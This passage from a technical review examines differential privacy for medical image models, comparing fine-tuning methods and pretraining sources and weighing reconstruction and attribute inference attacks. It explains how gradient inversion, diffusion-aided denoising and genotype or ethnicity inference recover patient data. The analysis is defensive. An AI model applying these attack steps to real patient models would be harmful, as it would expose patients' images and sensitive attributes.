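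In the pretraining study, LoRA had a higher AUROC than full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain was 0.100 for ImageNet weights, 0.026 for chest X-ray weights and 0.003 for random weights. Combining LoRA with chest X-ray weights gave the best results at ε ≤ 1. This combination cut the loss of AUROC from 0.038 to 0.018 on VinDr-CXR and from 0.055 to 0.025 on CheXpert. Each method had its own learning rate, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Training only the classifier also beat full fine-tuning in 10 settings, with an average gain of 0.021 across all 12.

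Freezing the network works badly when its features do not suit the new images. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. At ε = 8, training only the final layer gave an AUROC of 0.691, and training all the weights gave 0.808. At ε = 1, where the noise lowers accuracy more, the scores were much closer, at 0.677 and 0.693.

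### More data, larger batches and longer training

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give a rough formula for the privacy budget of DP-SGD,

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $T$ the number of steps and $N$ the number of training records. Each coordinate of the average gradient receives noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C / B$. Solving the formula for σ shows that this is about $C\sqrt{T}/(\varepsilon N)$. For a fixed number of steps, doubling the number of X-rays therefore halves the noise, or allows half the ε with the same noise.

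The batch size cancels out of this result, but the formula holds only for fairly large batches. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that with smaller batches, increasing the batch size still reduces the noise.

In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De and colleagues used larger networks, more computing and more pretraining data to classify 83.8% of ImageNet's everyday photographs correctly at ε = 0.5. They also combined large batches, group normalisation, several altered copies of each image, and averaging of the weights over training. According to Mokhtari and colleagues, such measures raised accuracy on a set of small photographs from 50.8% to 79.7%.

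Berrada and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 study, applied this approach to chest X-rays. They started from a network with 72 million weights that had been trained on 14 million everyday images, used much larger batches than usual, and tuned the noise multiplier carefully.

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

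In Berrada and colleagues' study, the loss on CheXpert at ε = 1 was 0.036. In the later pretraining study, the loss on the same collection at a similar ε was 0.146 for the ImageNet network. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different findings, networks and pretraining sets, but the difference suggests that weak training settings, including batches of only 128, caused much of the loss in the later study. Nobody has shown how far chest X-ray weights would keep their advantage over ImageNet weights with Berrada and colleagues' settings.

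The pretraining study argues that hospitals rarely have the resources for very large batches and long training. That is a fair point about long training, but large batches are less of an obstacle because software can add up the gradients of many small groups of images before each update, as Berrada and colleagues' program does. Each update then takes longer but needs no more memory.

Methods that work on everyday photographs do not always work on medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues tested De and colleagues' techniques on CheXpert and EyePACS at ε = 3:

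- **Normalisation** generally helped. For one network on EyePACS, it raised AUROC from 0.571 to 0.664.
- **Larger batches**, of 4,096 instead of 1,024 images, helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS. The number of passes was fixed, so the smaller EyePACS set allowed too few steps. With more passes, larger batches helped one of the EyePACS networks too.
- **Altered copies of each image** usually helped slightly on CheXpert and usually did slight harm on EyePACS. Mohammadi and colleagues had found no systematic test of this in medicine.
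- **Averaging the weights** helped only occasionally.

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, found a similar pattern in general image classification. They could reproduce the published results of all 11 techniques they examined, but only seven fully produced the promised improvement with other datasets or networks. They warn that noise makes private training so variable that a single lucky run can look like an improvement. A hospital should therefore repeat its comparisons before adopting a new technique.

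### Are the pretraining data really public?

The privacy guarantee of a privately fine-tuned network covers only the fine-tuning data. Researchers call the pretraining data "public" and leave them unprotected. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object that data anyone can download may still be sensitive. They give the example of Peter W., whose phone number the language model GPT-2 memorised from a web document. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertise the result as private, but the model could still reveal his number.

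Berrada and colleagues reply that unprotected pretraining data are "not a major limitation", because non-sensitive public datasets are widely available and need not resemble the private data, but they advise compiling such datasets with care. Their reply is mostly convincing for an X-ray classifier pretrained on ImageNet's photographs of dogs and aeroplanes, although ImageNet also contains some sensitive pictures of people.

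The reply fails for networks pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, the starting point that did best in the pretraining study. The dataset consists of patients' X-rays, and researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they can use it. An ethics board waived the requirement for patients' individual consent. If a hospital pretrains on these images without DP and then releases its fine-tuned network, the MIMIC-CXR patients have no guarantee against membership inference, however small the hospital's ε is.

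Private pretraining closes this gap, but it lowered the final AUROC by about 0.05 at every ε limit compared with ordinary pretraining on the same X-rays, and by 0.027 when the fine-tuning was not private. With private fine-tuning, the privately pretrained network still beat the ImageNet one in all 20 combinations of dataset and ε limit, and DINOv3 in 18 of them. Without private fine-tuning, it did slightly worse than DINOv3 on every dataset, so private pretraining is mainly useful to hospitals that also fine-tune privately.

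The two groups of patients get separate guarantees. The MIMIC-CXR patients keep an ε of 7.93, because fine-tuning does not reuse their images and so counts as post-processing. The hospital's own patients get the ε of the fine-tuning. Both guarantees cover single images, and an ε of 7.93 limits membership inference only weakly, especially for patients with several X-rays. The researchers tried only one pretraining budget, so the loss of accuracy under a stricter one is unknown.

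Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that public data help as much as standard tests suggest. In a popular test, researchers pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune on a set of small photographs whose ten classes all appear in ImageNet, so the network has little left to learn. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds, "Transfermania", where public data represent sensitive tasks such as diagnosis well, and "Privacyland", where they do not. In a later version of the paper, they accept Berrada and colleagues' X-ray results as evidence for Transfermania, but point out that the study did not compare them with those of a network trained privately from scratch.

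Tramèr and Kamath then helped Mokhtari and colleagues make such comparisons. The networks without pretraining used fixed, hand-designed image filters followed by a small trainable network. They retrained all the weights of the networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only a small classifier at the end of those pretrained on two billion web images.

| Pretraining data | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 |
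|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.637 | 0.674 |
| ImageNet | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.693 | 0.808 |
| Two billion web images | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

Pretraining on public images helped a great deal on the retinal photographs but only a little on the X-rays. After further tuning at ε = 3, the best CheXpert network without pretraining scored 0.822, marginally above the 0.820 of the best one pretrained on web images. The score of about 0.53 on CheXpert for the random-weight networks in the pretraining study therefore understates what private training can achieve without pretraining. But Berrada and colleagues reached 0.863 at ε = 1, well above all of these results, which suggests that a larger pretraining set combined with careful tuning does help.

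Tramèr and colleagues also object that the most accurate private models are often very large, so a hospital that cannot run one on its own computers has to send each new patient's data to a cloud service. This would protect the patients in the training data while reducing the privacy of the patients being diagnosed. The problem matters for large language models, but much less for the main network in the pretraining study and Berrada and colleagues' X-ray network, which have about 50 million and 72 million weights. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even a network with 250 million weights needs only about one gigabyte of memory.

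Private training without any public data still substantially reduces accuracy on many tasks. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) cites a fall in accuracy from over 95% to under 70% on small photographs at ε = 8, and proposes private pretraining supported by a small amount of public data. For tabular data, *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) examines artificial "surrogate" data as a substitute for real public records. In its results, pretraining on real public data raised the average AUROC of private models by 0.06 to 0.11 on one dataset, but by no more than 0.01 on another.

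## Does private training stop the reconstruction of patient images?

Private training has stopped a powerful reconstruction attack on medical images, even with very little noise. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, tested an attack that recovered nearly every image from networks trained without differential privacy. With private training, it recovered none, even at an ε of 10⁹. But an ε that large guarantees almost no privacy, and other attacks have since recovered images despite light noise.

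### How a gradient reveals an image

Gradient inversion tries to rebuild an image from the gradients that a hospital sends out in federated learning. In the simplest case, it takes only division. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and then adds an adjustable constant, the bias. The gradient for each weight is then the pixel's brightness multiplied by the gradient for the bias. If the bias has a gradient of 0.5 and a weight has a gradient of 0.4, the pixel's brightness must be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Doing this for every pixel gives an exact copy of the image:

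$$x = \frac{\nabla_{W} L}{\partial L / \partial b}$$

where $x$ is the image, $W$ the weights, $b$ the bias and $L$ the error.

This works perfectly only for a batch of one image. With more images, the hospital sends the average of their gradients, and the division returns a blend of the images.

Most diagnostic networks don't begin with a layer like this, so attackers usually search for the image instead. They start from a random image, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust it until that gradient matches the one the hospital sent. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the search as

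$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert \nabla_w L(w, x') - g \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient the attacker received and $x'$ is the current guess. Large batches make the search harder too, because the attacker has to find many images at once from a single gradient. According to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), attacks at the time had worked only on batches of up to 100 images.

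Early attacks on federated learning were also impractical when hospitals updated the averages stored in batch normalisation layers during training, as they normally would. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found this in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, then built an attack that works in that situation. Private training can't rely on this obstacle anyway, because DP-SGD has to avoid batch normalisation.

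DP-SGD changes the gradient in two ways. In the worst case for the hospital, the attacker has designed the network so that the gradient is simply a copy of the image. Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, write what this attacker sees as

$$\frac{x}{\max(\lVert x \rVert / C,\, 1)} + \mathcal{N}(0, C^2\sigma^2 I)$$

Clipping darkens the image, which the attacker can easily correct, and the noise covers it with random static. Protection therefore depends on how well the attacker can make out the image despite the static.

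### One patient's image or a typical one

In classical model inversion, the attacker takes a trained classifier and searches for the image to which it gives the highest probability of a class, such as pneumonia. The result is a typical member of that class. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) distinguishes this from its own attack, which recovers individual records.

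Differential privacy limits the recovery of an individual's image but does not similarly limit the recovery of a typical image of a disease, because the usual appearance of pneumonia, for example, hardly depends on any one patient. A privately trained network must still learn that appearance to recognise the disease. The noise may blur the typical image, but the medical experiments described here measured only the recovery of individual images, so they can't show by how much.

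The distinction disappears when a class contains only one person. Balle and colleagues mention face recognition, where each label represents one person. The same problem could arise if a hospital used a label for a rare disease that only one of its patients had. The typical image would then show that patient, and the DP guarantee would apply.

### Three attackers and three datasets

Ziller and colleagues wanted to know whether the attacker that differential privacy assumes is too powerful to be a sensible guide for hospitals. They trained networks from random starting weights on three datasets:

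- **RadImageNet** has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 categories.
- **HAM10000** has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The network had to identify the 1,954 that needed immediate treatment.
- **MSD Liver** has only 131 CT scans, on which the network had to outline the liver and its tumours.

The study's preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), describes the three attackers. The "worst-case" attacker already has the target image and only needs to match it to the model. The "relaxed" attacker doesn't have the image, but has an imaginary tool that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide whether the result is genuine. The researchers calculated upper limits on the success of these two attackers.

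The "realistic" attacker is a dishonest server in federated learning, which knows the size of the images but nothing about their content. In the experiment, the server added two layers to the front of the network so that it could recover images by division, and set the batch size to one. An image counted as reconstructed if its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was above 0.8. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

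The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for the first two datasets and Dice scores for the third. All are averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | ε | Performance | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 0.650 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 8 | 0.688 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 0.700 | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
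| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 0.708 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | No privacy | 0.718 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 0.375 | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 0.428 | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 10⁹ | 0.520 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | No privacy | 0.517 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | Liver 0.428, tumour 0.010 | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
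| MSD Liver | 8 | Liver 0.747, tumour 0.030 | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 20 | Liver 0.791, tumour 0.056 | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 10⁹ | Liver 0.912, tumour 0.297 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | No privacy | Liver 0.916, tumour 0.284 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives a worst-case risk of 15% for RadImageNet at ε = 32, but its table gives 13.18%, which is presumably the calculated figure.

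Networks trained on the two small datasets lost a lot of accuracy at ordinary privacy budgets. At ε = 1, the skin network was only slightly better than chance. The liver network failed to outline tumours even at ε = 20, although it wasn't good at this without privacy either. At ε = 10⁹, neither network lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but five runs per setting could easily miss a small loss. On RadImageNet, the private and non-private networks had different designs, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between them.

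The attack began to work at still larger budgets, and at ε = 10¹⁵ it recovered 39% of the liver images with an SSIM of at least 0.9. The budget at which the noise becomes too weak to stop it depends on the images and the attack.

### Why so little noise was enough

A rough calculation shows how an ε of 10¹² can give no meaningful guarantee against membership inference and still hide an image. The noise multiplier for the attack on RadImageNet at this budget was σ = 0.054. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels and the gradient contains one copy of it. The noise on each pixel is small compared with the length of the clipped gradient, but across all the pixels it forms a vector about 12 times as long as that gradient, so the attacker sees mostly noise.

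An attacker who already has the image can test for it much more easily. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) describes an attack that multiplies the noisy gradient by the candidate image's gradient, number by number, and adds up the products. Most of the noise cancels in this sum. With σ = 0.054, the signal is about 19 times the standard deviation of the remaining noise, so the attacker can be almost certain whether the image contributed to the noisy gradient.

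The limit on guessing a patient's exact diagnoses has a counterpart for images, which Balle and colleagues proved. If κ is the chance that the best guess made without the model comes close enough to the target, then with δ = 0 the chance of success with the model is at most

$$\gamma = \kappa \, e^{\varepsilon}$$

κ is tiny when the attacker knows almost nothing about the image. Suppose the image is a vector of 50,000 numbers, the attacker knows only that its norm is at most 1, and a guess within a distance of 0.5 counts as a success. Then κ is 0.5 to the power of 50,000, or about $e^{-34{,}657}$. Such an attacker would have practically no chance of success even at ε = 10,000.

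The same formula provides no protection at ε = 10⁹, which is far above 34,657. A real attacker also knows what X-rays look like, which makes κ much larger and the safe range of ε smaller. The theory therefore supports the idea that preventing reconstruction needs less noise than preventing membership inference, but not budgets as large as those in the table's bottom private rows.

Balle and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only the finished weights, as when a hospital trains alone and then publishes its model. This attacker already knows every training image except one. The team trained many models, each with a different image in place of the missing one, and used them to train another network to turn a model's weights into an image. This network recovered small photographs and handwritten digits from non-private models. On the digits, private training prevented recovery even at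 large values of ε, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The attack also failed when the attacker didn't know the random weights that training started from. A hospital that fine-tunes a public network loses this protection, because anyone can download the starting weights.

### Attacks that see through the noise

Ziller and colleagues' attack could be improved. They scored each image by its best single reconstruction rather than combining several noisy views of it, and the attack used no knowledge of what medical scans look like.

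Hayes and colleagues tested an attacker who combines the gradients from every training step and can subtract the contributions of every image except the target. The attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 on small colour photographs, far below 10⁹. These values don't carry over directly to medical scans, because the pictures were tiny and every image took part in every training step. But they do show that one attack's failure at a given ε is poor evidence that a better-informed attack would also fail.

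Schwethelm, Ziller and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of what images normally look like by using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn static into realistic pictures. The attacker extracts the noisy image from the gradient, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

C/σ measures the strength of the protection, with a lower value meaning more noise. At values of 5 or below, the reconstructions were unrelated to the original images. At around 20, they differed in detail but still had features such as the right sex and colours. At higher values, they became close copies. An attacker can judge a reconstruction without the original by running the generator several times, since the features that stay the same probably come from the real image.

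With C = 1, the noise in Ziller and colleagues' attack at the largest budgets corresponds to values of about 19 for RadImageNet, 50 for the skin photographs and 185 for the liver scans. This suggests that a diffusion model trained on similar images might recover recognisable patient images at ε = 10⁹. The comparison is rough because the whole gradient carried the image in Schwethelm and colleagues' attack, but only part of it did in Ziller and colleagues' attack. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs did worse on chest X-rays, although it still gave reasonable results when privacy was weak. Nobody seems to have tested one trained on medical scans.

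Ren and Zhang tested five attacks on chest X-rays in November 2026. Without a defence, the strongest attack, CI-Net, achieved an average SSIM of 0.95. Light DP-SGD noise reduced this only to 0.80, the threshold that Ziller and colleagues use for a successful reconstruction. Four times as much noise reduced it to 0.18. The network's accuracy was 91.2% without a defence, 85.2% with light noise and 85.0% with the stronger noise. The stronger noise therefore gave much more protection than the light noise, while lowering accuracy by only another 0.2 percentage points. Ren and Zhang used a type of network that is easier to attack than usual, so these SSIM values probably overstate the risk for an ordinary one.

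Training fewer weights doesn't remove the risk. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents an attack on federated networks that share only LoRA updates, the small corrections that also make private training more accurate. Under light noise and clipping, the new attack recovered the content of images better than an earlier one. Under strong noise, both attacks did much worse.

Ren and Zhang also propose NODE, a method meant to keep more accuracy. It adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so the network still moves in the right direction. In its stronger setting, NODE kept accuracy at 89.3% and reduced CI-Net's average SSIM to 0.06. They state a theorem that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with a matching noise level.

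That theorem can't be right. Because the noise is always at right angles to the true gradient, the dot product of the released and true gradients exactly equals the squared length of the true gradient. An attacker who knows the other images in the batch can calculate the gradient with and without a certain patient's X-ray and check which one satisfies this equality. NODE did well against the five attacks, but it has no DP guarantee.

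### What can be proved at moderate budgets

Hayes and colleagues calculated a much tighter limit on reconstruction than Balle and colleagues' formula gives. They assume the attacker has a shortlist, usually of ten images, that includes the target, so a blind guess is right 10% of the time. At ε = 4, the attacker's success rate could be at most about 20% if each training image entered 1% of the batches, and at most about 35% if it entered 99%. Their best attack reached about 15% and 32% in these two cases, so the limits are close to what an attacker can achieve.

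The reconstruction risk at the same ε can therefore differ considerably, depending on the batch size, the number of steps and the noise. This probably explains why the worst-case limit at ε = 8 is 0.04% for RadImageNet but 18% for the liver scans. Ziller and colleagues calculated the worst-case column with Hayes and colleagues' method, and the relaxed column with one by Georgios Kaissis and colleagues.

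The relaxed limits are much lower, but they hold only if the attacker does not have the target image. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022), which studies a similar relaxation, recommends reporting such limits only alongside the worst-case ones, to avoid misleading readers. Ziller and colleagues report both.

In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) prove a minimum for the average error of any attack. They compare it with the error of someone who never sees the model and guesses the average image. At ε = 8, the attacker's error on four sets of non-medical images must be at least 68 to 75% of that person's error. On photographs of faces at ε = 16, it must be at least 51%. The private network's accuracy on the faces was 96.1%, one percentage point below that of the non-private network.

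This limit covers an attacker who watches every training step and knows all the other images. But it's an average over the population, and in Bourne and Allison's tests some images were reconstructed with errors below it. An unusual scan could be one of these exceptions.

### Is very weak privacy worth using?

Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is "negligent" to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy. Their argument is good, because the added noise stopped an attack that otherwise recovered every image, while barely reducing accuracy. Even if a better attack succeeds despite the noise, it will take more work and probably produce a worse image.

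They also warn readers not to treat the results as "carte blanche" for arbitrarily large privacy budgets, because future attacks may come closer to the theoretical limits. They advise using a very large budget only if the alternative is no privacy at all. Ren and Zhang, and Schwethelm and colleagues, show that attacks can succeed despite light noise, which makes this warning more important.

A very large privacy budget also leaves patients exposed to membership inference. Ziller and colleagues consider this attack of little practical relevance, since the attacker must already have the patient's image. That's reasonable for a general collection of X-rays, but not for a dataset in which everyone has the same disease.

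Hospitals can stop much of this attack without adding noise. The dishonest server had to change the network and set the batch size to one, and Ziller and colleagues point out that a simple check would reveal this. When they kept the real batch size of 3,328 on RadImageNet, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without private training. But large batches aren't always available. The private liver network trained on one scan at a time, so a server wouldn't have needed to change the batch size.

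For a large dataset, the small gain in accuracy from a huge privacy budget does not justify the added worst-case risk. Raising the budget from ε = 8 to ε = 10¹² on RadImageNet increased the Matthews correlation by only 0.02, but it raised the worst-case limit on reconstruction success from 0.04% to 100%. These limits apply to each image, and some RadImageNet patients contributed several.

The choice is harder for small datasets. On the skin photographs, the same kind of change raised the correlation from 0.375 to 0.520, which could decide whether the network is useful. But Ziller and colleagues trained every network from random weights. They rejected pretraining because they thought everyday photographs would help little with medical images and feared that medical images used for pretraining would leak. Later results on retinal photographs show that pretraining on everyday images can help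 private training a great deal, so a hospital should try a pretrained network at an ε of about 8 before raising ε to a billion.

If that fails, adding a little noise is still better than adding none. The hospital should then publish its ε and tell patients that the noise has stopped certain attacks in tests. If it said only that the model was "protected by differential privacy", patients would reasonably expect a guarantee they don't have.

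## Do these defences stop attribute inference?

Differential privacy limits how much more an attacker can infer about training patients than about anyone else, but it doesn't stop attribute inference. The argument over whether this matters goes back to *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), in which Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues took a model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin and used it to guess the patient's genotype. They called this "model inversion", a term researchers now also use for reconstructing images.

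### Guessing a genotype from a dose

Too little warfarin can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear regression, which predicts the dose from a weighted sum of facts about a patient, on 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for testing. The records had no names and came from a public international collection. They stood in for confidential data.

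The attacker knows the model, its typical error, the patient's long-term dose and basic facts such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker runs the model once for each possible genotype and compares each prediction with the real dose. Suppose a patient takes 21 mg a week, and the model predicts 20 mg if her VKORC1 genotype is A/A, 30 mg if it is A/G and 40 mg if it is G/G. If the three genotypes are equally common and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg, then A/A is 54% likely, A/G 37% and G/G 9%, so the attacker guesses A/A.

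If the attacker doesn't know some of the other facts, the attack adds up the results over all their possible values and gives common values more weight:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_{t} \sum_{x:\, x_t = t} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here $x$ is a possible description of the patient that matches the known facts and has genotype $t$. The real dose is $y$, and the predicted dose is $f(x)$. The function π gives the probability of the real dose given the prediction, and $p_i(x_i)$ is how common the value $x_i$ is for attribute $i$.

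An attacker who always guessed the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right for 36% of patients. With the model, the attacker was right for up to 58%, about 5 percentage points less than a regression trained directly to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, where the most common genotype accounts for 75% of patients, the model did not improve on always guessing that genotype. The 36% baseline makes the VKORC1 attack look stronger than it was, because always guessing the most common genotype ignores the patient's race and dose, which help predict the genotype even without a model.

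### Private dosing in a simulated trial

Fredrikson and colleagues made the dosing model private in two ways. One method added noise to the function that the regression minimises during training. The other added noise to a histogram of how many patients have each combination of attributes, then trained an ordinary regression on artificial records made from the noisy histogram.

With the private regression at ε = 1 or below, the attacker guessed VKORC1 no better for training patients than for others, and at ε = 1 beat the baseline by only 5 points. At ε = 5 and above, the attacker again did better on training patients. An attacker with the published private histogram learned more, guessing VKORC1 correctly for up to about 63% of patients and doing better on training patients than on others even at ε = 0.25.

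The researchers then simulated a clinical trial with patients drawn from the 853 test records. Each patient started on a fixed 10 mg a day or on a dose based on either the non-private model or a private one. A physiological model predicted how quickly the patient's blood would clot over 90 days, with the dose adjusted at simulated clinic visits. The researchers used published risk figures to convert the clotting times into risks of stroke, bleeding and death. The table compares the private models with the fixed dose.

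| ε | Private regression | Regression from private histogram |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | More strokes, bleeding and deaths | More strokes, bleeding and deaths |
| 5 | More strokes, bleeding and deaths | More strokes and deaths, no significant change in bleeding |
| 20 and 100 | Fewer strokes and deaths, no significant change in bleeding | Fewer strokes, bleeding and deaths |

For ε of 5 or less, the risks were up to 1.26 times those of the fixed dose. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that no ε gave both acceptable privacy and acceptable treatment.

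The comparison with a fixed dose makes the harm from strict privacy look worse than it would be in practice, because no clinic has a reason to use a dosing model that does worse than giving everyone 10 mg. Patients would more realistically lose the benefit of personalised dosing.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were linear regressions rather than neural networks, and the work came two years before Abadi and colleagues adapted DP-SGD to deep networks. The trial can't show how much harm a private neural network would do today.

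### A leak or medical knowledge?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, that such inferences should not be treated as privacy breaches. In Jayaraman and Evans's summary, he argues that statistical inference is just "science". The VKORC1 gene affects how much warfarin people generally need, so anyone who knows the relationship can guess a patient's genotype from the dose, even if that patient never took part in a study.

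The warfarin results support him. The attack on VKORC1 beat the baseline by 22 points, but it was only 3 points more accurate for training patients than for the others. It would therefore have beaten the baseline by about 19 points for people whose records the model had never used.

Jayaraman and Evans reply that a person harmed by an inference doesn't care whether it came from their own record or from a pattern in everyone else's. They also point out that the "science" argument works only if the attacker already knows the pattern. Suppose an employer learns from a hospital's model that local patients with a certain combination of age, job and prescriptions usually have HIV. The employer could then infer that someone who has never visited the hospital probably has HIV, and that person could not have prevented this by withholding data.

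McSherry's argument is convincing when a patient is deciding whether to join a study, because staying out would not prevent the inference. It is weaker when a hospital is deciding whether to publish a model, because publication can give attackers a pattern they had no other way to learn. For warfarin, publication probably added little, because more than 50 papers on predicting doses from these genes had already appeared by early 2013.

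### Measuring each part

Suppose an attacker with access to the model guesses a genotype correctly for 70% of training patients and 68% of similar patients outside the training set. An attacker with the same background data but no model would be right for 60% of the outsiders. Only the 2-point difference between the two groups is attributable to training membership. The model adds another 8 points for everyone by revealing a pattern in the population, and the remaining 60 points don't depend on the model.

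Yeom and colleagues measure the 2-point difference and prove that differential privacy limits it. Their proof turns an attribute attack into a membership attack. The membership attack takes a complete record, hides the genotype, has the attribute attack guess it, and calls the record a member if the guess is right. The membership attack's true positive rate is therefore the attribute attack's success rate on training patients, and its false positive rate is the success rate on outsiders. The difference between the two rates is the membership advantage, which differential privacy already limits.

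With δ = 0, Yeom and colleagues' limit on the difference is $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. Above ε = 0.69 this is more than 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. Combining the two limits on true and false positive rates that apply to any membership attack gives a tighter result:

$$\text{success on members} - \text{success on non-members} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

| ε | Yeom and colleagues' limit | Tighter limit |
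|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.25 | 28 points | 12 points |
| 1 | None | 46 points |
| 8 | None | 99.9 points |

Yeom and colleagues define ε for replacing a record, so a guarantee defined for adding or removing one can correspond to an ε twice as large in this table. The limits are worst cases, and researchers have measured much smaller differences.

Differential privacy puts no limit on the 68%, but the noise it adds may still lower that figure by damaging the pattern the model has learned. This probably explains why the warfarin attack did so badly at ε = 1. The private regression had lost much of the link between genes and dose, so it was of little use to an attacker or a doctor.

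A small difference in attack accuracy between training patients and outsiders doesn't mean that an attribute is safe. Yeom and colleagues show that the difference depends on both overfitting and influence, which is how far the attribute moves the model's prediction. For example, an attribute might have two equally common values, and a model's dose predictions might have errors with a standard deviation of 5 mg for training patients and 10 mg for others. The attacker chooses the value whose predicted dose is closer to the real one.

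If the attribute changes the predicted dose by 10 mg, the attacker infers it correctly for 84% of training patients and 69% of outsiders. If it changes the dose by 40 mg, the attacker is right for almost 100% of training patients and 98% of outsiders. The difference between the two groups shrinks from 15 points to 2, although nearly everyone is now exposed. A hospital should therefore report the success rate on outsiders as well as the difference.

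Genetic data create a further difficulty because relatives share much of their DNA, so one person's record can reveal information about another. Fredrikson and colleagues cite Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who showed that differential privacy can leave evidence of a person's participation when records are correlated. If a patient and three relatives all join a study, the privacy guarantee is weaker for the family as a whole, just as a per-image guarantee is weaker for a patient with four X-rays.

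### A neural network trained on hospital records

Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether differentially private training protected against their search for Hispanic patients in the Texas hospital data. They attacked a neural network trained on 50,000 records to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. Hispanic patients made up 28% of the records.

The white-box attack uses the activations of individual neurons in the network. The attacker runs records with known ethnicity through the network and finds the ten neurons whose activations are most closely linked to being Hispanic. The attacker then scores each target patient using a weighted average of those ten activations. In the version below, a decision tree combines this score with an imputation model's guess. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident picks were right.

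| Records the attacker already has | Imputation, no model | Attack on non-private network | Attack on private network, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% | 57% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Private training did not reduce the attacker's success at inferring ethnicity. The differences between the last two columns are within the random variation between runs. But the network's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%, so the hospital would have lost about a third of its correct predictions.

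The noise removed the sign of overfitting. Without noise, the network was right for 61% of training records and 46% of new ones. With noise, it was right for 30% of both. The attacker with 5,000 records was right in 62% of its picks among training patients and 59% among outsiders. In two other versions of the attack, the differences were 1 and 7 percentage points. These figures cover only the attacker's best picks, not all patients, so they can't be compared directly with Yeom and colleagues' limits.

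Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the attack relied on patterns in the population. Jayaraman and Evans looked for Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack identified with high confidence but imputation would have missed, and found about 39 per run. They then trained a new network without these patients' records. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 other patients had become exposed.

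In a test on US census records, the attacker tried to identify Asian people. Accuracy at predicting high incomes stayed at 86% with private training, but the attack again worked about as well as it did without it, and slightly better in some settings. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise may have accidentally strengthened the link between some neurons and the sensitive attribute.

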